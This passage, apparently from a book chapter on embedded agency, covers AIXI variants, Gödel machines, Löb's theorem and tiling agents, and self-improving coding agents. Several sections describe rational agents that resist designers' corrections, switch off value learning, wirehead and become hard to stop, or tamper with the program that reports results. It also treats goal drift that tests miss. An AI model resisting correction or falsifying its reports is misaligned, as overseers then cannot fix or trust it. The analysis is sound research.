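Self-AIXI learns about its policy and its environment separately. A more thoroughly embedded agent would assume that the same laws produce both, and apply Solomonoff's prior to the whole sequence of actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI, and test it in a very simple environment, where each percept is a copy of the action just taken. AIXI learns this rule. But for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never reliably learns it, and the probability it gives to the percepts it has received goes to zero.

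The failure comes from treating actions as something to explain. The sequences in question are uncomputable, so no hypothesis explains them fully, and trying to predict the actions disturbs the weights of the hypotheses that predict the percepts. AIXI takes its actions as given and explains only the percepts.

Wyeth and Hutter also prove that a small change, normalising the agent's probabilities, restores some of the learning. As with AIXI, joint AIXI's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because some programs never print another symbol. Normalising divides each probability by the total, so that 0.6 and 0.2 become 0.75 and 0.25. The probability that the agent gives to the correct next percept then approaches 1 in every deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. Nobody knows whether this extends to environments that involve chance. The negative result is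 also limited, because it assumes that an adversary picks the actions, and joint AIXI may never pick such a sequence itself.

A reflective oracle closes this gap by letting the agent include its own policy among its hypotheses. Wyeth combines the two ideas in an agent called self-reflective AIXI, and shows that with the oracle it hardly matters whether the agent starts with one joint mixture or two separate ones, because both assign every history the same probability up to a constant factor. So an agent that starts as a dualist can learn that it is embedded, and one that starts as embedded can learn that the dualist picture is accurate in its world. Wyeth also tried to prove that such an agent acts almost optimally as long as it is confident enough that it will continue to be itself, but has since added a note to the published theorem saying that the proof is broken.

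### Copies and cooperation

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a framework from researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, builds on all of this work. Each agent has beliefs about universes that include itself, instead of about environments separate from it. Its own choices therefore become evidence about what similar agents will do.

The standard example is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same program. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A dualistic agent treats its opponent's move as fixed, so it defects, because defecting scores higher whatever the opponent does. An embedded agent that gives probability *q* to its copy making the same choice expects 3*q* from cooperating and *q* + 5(1 − *q*) from defecting. It cooperates if *q* is above 5/7, or about 71%. The embedded agent is following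 evidential decision theory, which means choosing the action that would be the best news about the world. Philosophers disagree about whether this is rational, since cooperating doesn't cause the copy to cooperate.

In this framework, the belief in similarity comes from the Solomonoff prior. Describing a universe with two unrelated agents takes two programs, while describing one with two copies of the same agent takes one program and a short instruction to use it twice. If each program is 1,000 bits long, the universe with copies gets nearly 2<sup>1000</sup> times as much weight. With a reflective oracle, the agents can model each other without an infinite regress. They settle into a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent does the best it can according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how much the others resemble it. This can include forms of cooperation that a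 Nash equilibrium rules out.

### What remains unbounded

Reflective AIXI, Self-AIXI, joint AIXI and the agents of *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* all have unlimited computing power, so none of them is smaller than its world the way Emmy is. Orseau and Ring's agent is the exception because it gets only the time and memory its environment provides, but choosing the best initial program for it would take more computation than any real designer has.

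An agent with unlimited computing power never needs a calculator or a notepad, or has to decide which questions are worth thinking about. Wyeth no longer expects the theory of AIXI to explain how a limited agent should do these things. A complete theory of bounded, embedded agents would have to provide something like the best program for a given physical machine, which would solve nearly every problem in AI except which goals to give the machine. Wyeth thinks MIRI's researchers set a very high standard by asking for such a theory. They have made a start with logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved yet. Demski and Garrabrant describe it as aiming to avoid sure losses only on bets that someone could work out quickly.

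### Successful dualists

Wyeth's more general reply to the critics is that dualists can do very well. People believed in immaterial souls for thousands of years and survived. Evolution seems to have protected them from the worst dangers through mechanisms such as pain, without giving them a correct theory of the self, and they still eventually discovered neuroscience. Wyeth also points out that the standard training of language models does nothing to address embeddedness, although many people expect these models to become generally intelligent. If roboticists can work around the problem, a small modification of AIXI might too.

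Language models support Wyeth's conclusion, but they don't show that AIXI's kind of dualism is harmless. A language model predicts a single sequence that contains both its own outputs and the replies it receives, so it is closer to joint AIXI than to AIXI. Its training data includes a great deal about computers, software faults and language models. Embeddedness isn't an explicit goal of its training, but its design doesn't prevent it from learning that it runs on a machine that someone can switch off.

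The comparison with humans is weaker for an agent that improves itself. Our ancestors could survive being wrong about how their brains worked because they had no way to rewrite them. Any edit an AI makes to its own code could destroy it, as a falling anvil would. Pain wouldn't protect it much, since a bad edit may damage the part that detects harm.

An agent may also find upgrades to itself harder to understand than damage. In Wyeth's proposal, engineers can teach an agent what it is like to lose part of its mind by temporarily disabling parts of it. A commenter pointed out that the agent has no comparable way to predict what it would do if it were ten times smarter, let alone what that version would do after upgrading itself several more times. Wyeth agreed that this might be harder, and that it was an open question whether the agent could learn to seek more computing power.

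Wyeth wants to delay self-improving AI and would be relieved by a proof that an agent can't improve itself without understanding that it is embedded in the world. Developers could then try to build useful systems that lack this understanding. But the relief would be limited, because such a system could still be very good at AI research and could design a successor that has this understanding.

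## Self-modification justified by proof

An AI that edits its own code needs a way to tell good edits from bad ones before it makes them. Mathematical proof is the strictest method available. An agent could change itself only after proving that the change serves its goals, and if its axioms were true, it could make any number of changes without making a bad one. But such an agent has trouble approving even a copy of itself, though this should be the easy case of premise 4. The agent has a precisely defined goal, can read its own code, and has unlimited time to think.

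### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist best known for work on neural networks, designed such an agent. The program that Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites. It starts with some ordinary learning algorithm for dealing with the world and a proof searcher that looks for improvements to the whole program. The searcher reasons from six groups of axioms:

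- Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory.
- Reward axioms assign values to inputs and costs to actions and computations.
- Environment axioms contain whatever the programmers know about the world, which may be only that some computer program could simulate it.
- Axioms of arithmetic, probability and string manipulation let the machine reason about uncertain quantities.
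- Initial-state axioms list the starting contents of memory, including the machine's own program.
- Utility axioms define the goal, such as the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life.

The searcher runs short programs that write proofs, and it divides its time among them much as Levin search does, with more for the shorter ones. These programs can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference, or recording something the machine has just read from its own memory, so they can't produce an invalid proof. Eventually one of them may propose a replacement program and prove that

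$$u\bigl[s(t_1)\oplus(\mathit{switchbit}=1),\,Env(t_1)\bigr]>u\bigl[s(t_1)\oplus(\mathit{switchbit}=0),\,Env(t_1)\bigr]$$

Here *s* is the state of the machine, *Env* is the state of the environment, and *t*<sub>1</sub> is a moment slightly in the future, which leaves time to check the proof. The left side is the expected utility of running the replacement at *t*<sub>1</sub>, and the right side is the expected utility of leaving the current program to go on searching. The machine switches to the replacement once it has the proof.

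To meet this condition, switching now must be worth more than keeping the current program while the searcher looks for other replacements. Suppose the current program would earn 100 if it never changed, and the searcher has found a replacement that would earn 120. If the searcher would find another one worth 200 a minute later, then leaving the program alone is worth almost 200, and the machine can't prove that switching now is better. By Schmidhuber's optimality theorem, if the axioms are consistent, any switch the machine makes has a higher utility than waiting for a later one. The proof takes a few lines because the right side of the condition already includes every replacement the searcher might find. As with AIXI, the optimality follows almost directly from the definition, and the difficult part is meeting the condition.

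Schmidhuber wanted to remove the enormous constants in Hutter's algorithms. Hutter's proof searcher is fixed, so it wastes the same astronomical amount of time whatever it discovers. A Gödel machine's utility function can take computing time into account, so the machine has a reason to speed up its own proof searcher. It could start with AIXItl as its learning algorithm. In a world where repeatedly pressing a lever earns the maximum reward, a short proof might then show that the machine should abandon AIXItl's extremely long preparations and press the lever.

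### Why nobody has built one

The machine has to find its first improvement with its initial proof searcher, so it can't speed up the search until that search has succeeded. If the shortest program that writes a suitable proof has 100 instructions, chosen from a set of 32, the searcher spends about one part in 10<sup>150</sup> of its time on that program. A better theorem prover would help, but the machine also has to prove a theorem comparing two whole futures of a program acting in the world. Someone would have to write axioms about that world that are true and strong enough to support the comparison.

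The machine also has to ignore every improvement whose benefit it can't prove. Schmidhuber accepts this limit, which follows from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and writes that humans "cannot do much either" when no proof exists. This is too pessimistic about humans, since engineers routinely improve software without proving that their changes help.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that the limit applies to every gate, meaning any program that compares the current agent with a proposed replacement and always answers "accept" or "reject". A replacement can contain a copy of the gate, run it on the replacement's own code, and output a wrong answer if the gate accepts and the right one if it rejects. So every gate either accepts a change for the worse or rejects a real improvement. Moser and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified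 mathematics. They also prove that randomness doesn't help a gate whose chance of error is at most a third, and that a gate fails in the same way if it only has to pick one improvement from a list of proposals.

A Gödel machine with true axioms errs only by rejecting improvements, which is the safer mistake. The candidate in the proof is contrived, and the theorem doesn't show that useful improvements tend to be unprovable. But engineers who have tried to build something like a Gödel machine have mostly dropped the proofs. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos et al., 2026), which Schmidhuber co-wrote, describes coding agents that approximate a Gödel machine by editing their own code and using test results to decide which changes to keep.

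### Löb's theorem

Another difficulty appears when the replacement program also acts on proofs. Let *T* be a formal theory that includes ordinary arithmetic, and write □*P* for "*T* proves *P*". Löb's theorem, which the program choosing between $5 and $10 fell foul of, is

$$\text{if } T\vdash \Box P\rightarrow P,\ \text{ then } T\vdash P$$

where ⊢ means "proves". In words, if a theory can prove "if I can prove *P*, then *P* is true", it can already prove *P*. Anyone who trusts *T* would happily accept □*P* → *P* for every statement *P*. But *T* itself can prove it only for the statements that it proves anyway.

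The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself:

1. By Gödel's method, construct a sentence *L* that is equivalent to "if *T* proves *L*, then *P*", or □*L* → *P*.
2. Suppose *T* proves *L*. Then *T* proves □*L* → *P*. It also proves □*L*, because it can check any proof that exists. Combining the two, it proves *P*. *T* can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves □*L* → □*P*.
3. By assumption, *T* proves □*P* → *P*, so it also proves □*L* → *P*.
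4. But □*L* → *P* is equivalent to *L*, so *T* has proved *L*.
5. Since *T* has proved *L*, it can prove □*L*, and step 3 then gives *P*.

If *P* is the statement 0 = 1, then □*P* → *P* means that *T* is consistent. A theory that proves its own consistency therefore proves that 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The argument relies on few features of formal arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that the standard logics of knowledge and belief have the same problem once an agent can form self-referential sentences. Most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy use these logics. In the usual logic of knowledge, whatever an agent knows is true, and the agent knows this about itself. By Löb's theorem, it then knows everything, including contradictions. The paper proposes weaker logics that avoid this result.

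### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, applied the theorem to self-modification. They call an agent "tiling" if it will approve building agents very similar to itself, with the same goals. The name comes from the way identical tiles can cover a floor. Suppose an agent with a goal *G* performs an action *b* only if *T* proves *b* → *G*, meaning that the action achieves the goal. The agent is considering a successor that uses the same rule and theory.

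1. The agent needs a proof in *T* that building the successor achieves *G*.
2. It can't go through the successor's actions in advance, because a cleverer successor will think of actions that the agent hasn't. It knows only that the successor will perform an action *b* if it has found a proof of *b* → *G*.
3. So the agent can prove that if the successor performs *b*, then □(*b* → *G*).
4. To conclude that *G* will come about, it has to get from "*T* proves that *b* achieves *G*" to "*b* achieves *G*". It needs □(*b* → *G*) → (*b* → *G*) for every action *b* that the successor might take.
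5. By Löb's theorem, *T* can prove this only if it already proves *b* → *G* for each of those actions, including melting down its own processor.

So either *T* proves every action acceptable, which makes its proofs worthless, or the agent can't approve the successor in this way. The successor's reasoning is exactly as good as the agent's own, and the agent could check any single proof the successor showed it, but it can't guarantee all of the successor's proofs in advance. The same applies to an agent that edits its own code and wants to keep acting on proofs afterwards. A Gödel machine can still switch to a program that only presses levers, because the benefit of switching doesn't depend on any later proofs.

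However, a stronger theory can justify trusting a weaker one. Let *T*<sub>0</sub> be ordinary arithmetic, and let *T*<sub>1</sub> be *T*<sub>0</sub> with the extra axiom "if *T*<sub>0</sub> proves φ, then φ is true" for every statement φ. *T*<sub>2</sub> extends *T*<sub>1</sub> in the same way, and *T*<sub>3</sub> extends *T*<sub>2</sub>. An agent that starts with *T*<sub>3</sub> can then have a chain of three successors.

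| Agent | Acts on proofs in | Can prove the soundness of | Can approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | *T*<sub>3</sub> | *T*<sub>2</sub>, *T*<sub>1</sub>, *T*<sub>0</sub> | First successor |
| First successor | *T*<sub>2</sub> | *T*<sub>1</sub>, *T*<sub>0</sub> | Second successor |
| Second successor | *T*<sub>1</sub> | *T*<sub>0</sub> | Third successor |
| Third successor | *T*<sub>0</sub> | None of these | No further successor of this kind |

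Each generation trusts a weaker theory than the one before, and the last can't justify building a successor. This may matter less in practice than it seems to, because *T*<sub>0</sub> is strong enough for nearly everything that engineers want to prove about programs, and starting at *T*<sub>1,000,000</sub> takes hardly any more code than starting at *T*<sub>3</sub>. But an agent that can improve itself only a fixed number of times, trusting a weaker theory each time, hardly fits the idea of an open-ended process in which every generation is better than the last.

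### Partial ways round it

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to make the chain infinite. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), each agent in both chains can justify activating the next one, and no agent's theory falls below a strength fixed at the start. But agents in an infinite chain may keep putting off a task. Suppose one of them has to press a button once, at any time. An agent may reason that its successor will act only on a proof that the button will get pressed, so it can safely leave the job to the successor. If every agent reasons like this, none of them ever presses the button. The agent in MIRI's 2014 paper could put off its task forever for this reason.

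The constructions also work mainly for agents that reason with certainties. New evidence can lower a probability but cannot undo a proof, so a successor may reasonably reject a plan that its parent thought well supported. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offer only what they call a very crude extension to probabilities and leave open how an agent with limited time should choose its successors.

Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, got further with expected utility. Each agent in this design has a fallback plan, and departs from it only on a proof that another action is at least as good. Such an agent can approve a successor if it proves four things:

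- the successor follows the same kind of rule, using some theory *T*′;
- the successor's fallback plan is at least as good as the agent's own;
- whatever *T*′ proves is true;
- the successor will run as written.

The last condition can be relaxed. If the agent's fallback is worth 10, the successor's is worth 12, and a failed installation is worth nothing, the agent can accept a 10% risk of failure, because 0.9 × 12 is 10.8, but not a 20% risk, because 0.8 × 12 is only 9.6. Soares showed that agents in Botworld, the grid where Rob met Omega, can meet the conditions. But because of Löb's theorem, the agent can't prove that its own theory is sound, so the third condition still requires *T*′ to be weaker than *T*.

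Replacing proof with probability weakens the obstacle. In 2013 Paul Christiano and colleagues showed that a system can consistently assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, provided its information about them has some error, however small. A sentence such as "this sentence has a probability below one half" then gets a probability of exactly one half, and the system can't determine whether the true value is slightly above or below that. The proof establishes only that such an assignment exists, and no program can compute it.

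Logical induction, which MIRI researchers published in 2016, is computable and learns to trust its future self. If it supposes that it will give some statement a probability of at least 90% next year, it comes to give the statement roughly that probability now. This is close to what an agent needs to approve a successor that thinks for longer. However, the guarantee holds only in the limit, there is no useful estimate of when the trust becomes reliable, and the algorithm is far too slow to run. The guarantee also covers only beliefs, while a theory of successors has to cover decisions too.

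More recent work accepts some error. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* starts from a 2025 theorem about agents that know exactly how their future selves will choose, and replaces this knowledge with an estimate that may be off by ε. The error carries over to the conclusion without growing, so the agent may wrongly prefer a self-modification, but by at most ε. The agent becomes stable only if learning shrinks ε towards zero for every modification it might make, and nobody has shown that it will. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. It concludes that these obstacles limit recursive self-improvement without ruling it out.

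### The case for proof

The usual reason for wanting proofs is that small risks add up. Suppose each modification has a 0.1% chance of ruining the agent's goals, independently of the others. The goals then have about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 modifications and about a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000. Testing can reduce the risk per modification, but each new modification brings a new risk. Proofs from the same axioms share a single risk, that the axioms are false, and this risk doesn't grow with the number of modifications. Yudkowsky thinks that something like proof may therefore suit changes to the parts of an AI that represent its goals, at least early on, when the changes take place inside a computer chip, one of the few places predictable enough for exact reasoning.

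Hibbard objects in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that an agent can't prove anything about the outside world without assuming prior probabilities for its observations and for the reliability of its memory. He argues that these assumptions are arbitrary, so the proofs are no more reliable than statistical calculations. This seems right about plans to cure a disease or win an election. But Yudkowsky had in mind changes like replacing a sorting routine with a faster one, and the objection is weaker against a proof that both routines return the same results.

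Readers who discussed the paper on LessWrong were more doubtful about its relevance. One said that AI might take any of perhaps 10<sup>10</sup> equally likely forms, so results about a single form would probably never matter. The same reader compared the project to studying how China's economy, which is also a powerful self-improving process, could avoid ever shrinking. Yudkowsky answered that a good theorem about a self-reproducing economy would be interesting too. He compared the work to describing a perfect chess player with infinite computing power. Such a description is far from a real chess program, he said, but people who can't give it are confused about chess. Other commenters agreed that nobody needs to solve the Löb problem to build an AGI, but said that it matters for an AGI that has to modify itself and remain safe.

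The comparison with chess is partly right. The Löbian obstacle does expose a confusion, since most people would expect an ideal reasoner to be able to trust an exact copy of itself. But language models, unlike chess programs, weren't built as simplified versions of an ideal.

### A fixed program that improves another program

The obstacle arises when a program has to approve its own future reasoning. One response avoids this by dividing the machine into two programs. *O* acts in the world, and at first does nothing. *M*, which never changes, has a utility function and beliefs about the world, and it searches for proofs that some other program would achieve more than *O*. When it finds one, it replaces *O* with that program and continues the search.

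*M* compares the two programs as if each would run unchanged, so it doesn't have to predict its own later decisions. It can find many simple improvements to *O* without running into the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem. If *O* also acts on proofs, *M* needs a stronger theory than *O*'s, but the theories don't have to keep getting weaker, because *M* can use *T*<sub>1</sub> forever and approve one program after another that uses *T*<sub>0</sub>. This arrangement also seems to be only a little slower than full self-modification. A fully self-modifying machine might need a century to find its first improvement, and *M* could find a version of *O* that improves itself in the same time.

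*Paradoxes of rational agency* supports a similar division. The difficulty becomes manageable if the second agent is only allowed to think, while the first decides what to do, or if a machine is allowed to rewrite only some parts of its code. A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, a post about research on tiling agents, likewise hoped for work that assumes a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm, with a very capable AI underneath it.

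The division has drawbacks. Because *M* ignores the replacements it might find later, it may install a program that prevents a much better one. The Gödel machine's condition rules this out. If *M* approves a version of *O* that builds its own successors, the chain of weaker theories starts again inside *O*. The design also inherits AIXI's dualism, so *O* might destroy the computer that runs *M*. To guard against this, *M* would have to take into account that *O* can damage or alter it, and it would then be reasoning about its own future again.

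Still, the reply shows that the Löbian obstacle applies to one way of organising self-improvement. Human institutions often use another, choosing which changes to accept by a fixed rule. The fixed program can also be simple, as long as it can recognise improvements that something else invents.

### Whether a rational agent would keep its goals

The agents discussed so far want to keep their goals but have trouble proving that they will. An agent might also change its goals deliberately. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that intelligent systems would resist changing their goals, because an agent's goal is more likely to be achieved if its future versions still pursue it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues found in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) that this argument depends on how the agent calculates expected utility.

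In their model, each action has two parts. One affects the world, and the other chooses the policy or the utility function that the agent will have in the next step. An agent that Everitt and colleagues call realistic gives an action *a*, after a history *h*, the value

$$Q_t(ha)=\mathbb{E}_{e}\bigl[\,u_t(hae)+\gamma\,V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}(hae)\,\bigr]$$

where *e* is the next percept and γ, a number below 1, is the discount factor that makes later utility count for less. The subscripts matter most. The agent judges the future by *u*<sub>t</sub>, the utility function it has now, but it predicts its future behaviour from π<sub>t+1</sub>, the policy that the action will give it. A hedonistic agent uses the future utility function *u*<sub>t+1</sub> instead of *u*<sub>t</sub>. An ignorant agent keeps *u*<sub>t</sub> but assumes that it will go on following its present policy whatever it does to itself.

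Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that changes its utility function to one that always returns 1. Suppose γ is 0.9, so a utility of 1 in every step is worth 10 in total. The agent earns 0.6 per step if it plays honestly. After the change, it would play carelessly and earn about 0.1 by the original utility function.

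| Agent | Value of honest play | Value of typing the command | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Changes its goal |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | About 1 | Keeps its goal |

Everitt and colleagues prove that each result holds in general. A hedonistic agent can always reach the highest possible value by giving itself a goal that any situation satisfies. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to enjoy this, and might be hard to stop. The ignorant agent has no motive to modify itself, but also no reason to protect its goals, so it may damage itself by accident. Agents built on a dualistic view of the world are typically ignorant in this sense because they don't understand that their actions can alter them, which connects premise 4 with premise 3.

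A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will only change to policies that act equally well by its original utility function. The proof is by induction. If the agent acts optimally now, it won't install a policy that would do worse after some possible percept, because keeping the old policy would have a higher expected utility. So the next policy also acts optimally, and the same reasoning applies to it. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its calculations, and its designers don't need to penalise self-modification.

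The theorem assumes that the agent is a perfect optimiser and knows what every modification would do, so the Löbian obstacle never comes up. It covers only the situations the agent actually reaches. It also doesn't rule out other kinds of cheating. For example, the chess player might alter the program that reports who has won.

Goal preservation can be unwelcome too. If the designers made a mistake in the original utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the utility function to change as the agent learns what people value, the agent may modify itself to stop learning. It may also remove any built-in tendency to explore, because exploring usually lowers expected utility.

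### How small errors can grow

No real agent is a perfect optimiser. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, used the same model to study agents whose first choice, including its consequences for all later versions, falls short of the best possible expected utility by at most ε. They proved that by step *t* the expected loss from then on, compared with keeping the original policy, can be as large as

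$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

and that agents exist which come within a factor of γ of this limit. The second term is the most utility any agent could lose.

The loss can grow because of discounting. With γ at 0.99, the agent can lose at most 100. Suppose ε is 0.01, a ten-thousandth of that. A loss 100 steps away counts for only 37% as much as the same loss today, so the agent can accept a later error that it would reject today. The possible loss is about 0.027 after 100 steps and about 1.5 after 500, and it reaches the full 100 after about 920. By the agent's original calculation, complete failure at that point counts as a loss of only 0.01. The possible loss grows faster when γ is lower. Somebody who really cared that little about the distant future would have no reason to object, but designers often add a discount factor just to make planning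 easier.

Tětek and colleagues also considered perfect optimisers with errors in their knowledge, such as a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs or the wrong discount factor. These agents lose no more with self-modification than without it. If the utility function is wrong by at most ε in each step and the discount factor is γ, the loss at any time is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that is 2 out of a possible 100. Such an agent pursues a slightly wrong goal perfectly, and it would judge any further drift to be a mistake. By contrast, an agent that optimises imperfectly can approve a successor that is slightly worse at approving successors.

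Tětek and colleagues stress that the bound is a worst case. It describes agents that make the most damaging errors their limit allows, while ordinary errors would be partly random and might cancel out. The agents in the model can also rewrite themselves completely at every step.

A stricter test for accepting changes won't necessarily prevent the drift. Moser and colleagues show that a gate can give guarantees again if improvement is defined as a higher score within a fixed number of steps, because the gate can then run each candidate from a finite list. But they also construct a chain of updates in which each update raises this score while lowering the performance people care about.

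Tětek and colleagues assume that nobody corrects the agent. If people restored it to its original standard every 100 steps, the bound would reset each time, and in the example the possible loss would stay below about 0.03. This would be a simple remedy if the agent allowed it, but an agent that has drifted has the same reason as any other to protect its current goals. The better it is at predicting the effects of self-modification, the more clearly it will foresee how the correction would change them.

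## Self-modification justified by testing

Engineers rarely prove that a change to a program will help. They make the change, run tests, and keep it if the results improve. An AI can modify itself in the same way, without axioms about the world and without having to trust its own future reasoning. Nobody has built the original Gödel machine, which changes itself only after proving that the change will help, but several groups have built systems that rely on tests. These systems can accept a bad change, and their tests measure only part of what people want from them.

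### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a coding agent that edits its own code. The agent consists of a language model, which never changes, and a Python program that gives the model instructions and tools. The first version had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing files and overwriting them. The system keeps an archive of working versions and adds to it by repeating five steps:

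1. It picks a parent from the archive.
2. A second language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed, and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change to a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new version on 10 programming tasks, and on 50 more if it can still edit code.
5. If the new version works, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

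The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n}$$

where α is the share of tasks the version solves and *n* is the number of working children it already has. A version that solves 50% of the tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves only 30% but has no children gets about 0.12, so the search often returns to mediocre versions that it has neglected. This can pay off later. The best agent's line of descent included two versions that scored worse than their parents.

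Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. After 80 rounds, the system solved 50% of the tasks in a sample of SWE-bench Verified, up from 20%, and 38% of those in a sample of Polyglot, up from 14%. Among other changes, it had added a tool for replacing part of a file and a procedure for making several attempts at a task and having a language model choose the best one.

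To find out which parts of the design mattered, Zhang and colleagues switched them off.

| Design | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best version as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First version makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the first version makes every edit, better agents can't use their skills to make further improvements. The search still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, and the full system gained 30, so the evidence for recursive self-improvement is the 11-point difference. The full system also broke itself less often, since 51% of its new versions could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the first version made every edit. But a full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, and a run without self-editing or without the archive cost about $10,000, so the budgets weren't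 equal.

The fixed language model limits how far this process can go, because a better program can only make better use of the same model. Some improvements carried over to other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the program that evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19% for the original program. But the program that evolved on Polyglot with a different model, o3-mini, only raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score there from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future systems could rewrite their own training code and produce new models. They didn't try this because of the computation it would take.

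### Predicting which agents will improve

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents with high scores, on the assumption that agents that are good at programming are also good at improving themselves. Wang and colleagues tested this assumption with their Huxley-Gödel Machine and found it weak. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, a version's own score correlated at only 0.29 with the best result among its descendants.

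Their system instead judges a version by its clade, meaning the version and all its descendants, and pools their test results. Suppose version A passes 30 of 60 tests and its descendants pass 100 of 240, while version B passes 24 of 60 and its descendants pass 130 of 240. A's own score is better, but B's clade passes 51% of its tests and A's only 43%, so B is more likely to be the next parent. This measure had a correlation of 0.78 with later success. Those correlations give more weight to versions with more tests. If every version counts equally, they are 0.41 and 0.51, a much smaller difference.

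Starting from an agent that solved 40% of the 60 tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% and the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3%, a difference of only two tasks. The difference in computation is more convincing, since the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231. In a longer run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the Huxley-Gödel Machine went from 53.2% to 61.4%.

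Scores from different years mostly can't be compared, because they were achieved with different language models. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), Liu and colleagues have since reached 78.3% on the same 60 tasks with another model.

Wang and colleagues also proved that a system with access to the true potential of every clade could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters and that every test can be repeated under the same conditions. These assumptions are reasonable for a coding agent in a sandbox, but an agent working in the world can't start over if a bad modification destroys it.

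### Editing the editor and the examiner

Both systems use a fixed procedure to organise the search, and the Darwin Gödel Machine also uses fixed instructions to propose changes. Its design works best when the task is programming, because the same skill helps the agent edit itself. An agent that got better at writing poetry would not get better at rewriting its code.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts the part that does the task and the part that edits the code into one program, so that the editing part can also edit itself. On one task, predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, accuracy on unseen papers rose from 0% to 71%. The first agent scored zero only because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so part of this gain was trivial. When the editing part couldn't edit itself, however, the typical run stayed at zero. A Darwin Gödel Machine adapted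 to the task by hand reached 59%, which was not significantly different from 71%.

The editing part had learned to keep a memory of earlier attempts and to track performance. When the researchers moved it to a new task, grading solutions to mathematics olympiad problems, it produced much better agents than the original editing part did. This is more direct evidence that a system can improve its ability to improve. But the experiments used a fixed model, fixed tests and a limited number of rounds, and the researchers say the results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

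*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović et al., 2026) lets the tests change too. No program can check whether a scientific paper is good, so an AI reviewer grades the papers that AI writers produce. In each stage of the search, one fixed reviewer does all the grading while rival reviewers evolve. The system tests the rivals on papers that humans have already accepted or rejected, and a rival replaces the current reviewer only if it does better on these papers. The system then erases every score that depended on the old reviewer, because the two reviewers' scores aren't comparable.

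Iacob and colleagues also evolved a code reviewer to supplement the ordinary tests on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark. With GPT-6 Astra at a low reasoning setting, the resulting agent solved 82.1% of unseen tasks, compared with 75.0% for an agent from a search with fixed tests and 68.8% for the model in a simple program. The model in the simple program solved 83.0% at the high setting, so the whole search raised the score about as much as switching to the high setting did.

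### Luck and compounding errors

A system that tries many changes and keeps the highest-scoring version will partly select for luck. Suppose 80 versions each have a 40% chance of solving any given task, and each attempts 60 tasks. The best score will typically be about 55%, although no version is better than the others. The Darwin Gödel Machine reduces this problem by testing the leading versions on more tasks, but doesn't eliminate it. Its best Polyglot agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks used for selection and 30.7% on the full benchmark. The original agent scored about 14% on both, so the real gain was nearer 17 points than 24.

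More testing solves this problem when the tests measure how well an agent writes code. Rare but serious faults are harder to find, and their risks add up over many changes, which is the usual reason for wanting proofs. If each accepted change has an independent 1% chance of causing a harmful shift in the agent's goals that the tests don't detect, the chance of no such shift after 100 changes is about 37%. Raising that chance to 95% would require reducing the risk per change to about 0.05%.

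Ordinary tests are unlikely to show that the risk is that low. If a modified agent misbehaves in one out of 10,000 situations, it has about a 90% chance of passing all of 1,000 randomly chosen tests.

The calculation assumes that nobody ever reverses a harmful change. An archive makes reversing one easy, because people can go back to an earlier version and continue from there. But they first have to discover that something went wrong.

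### A budget for mistakes

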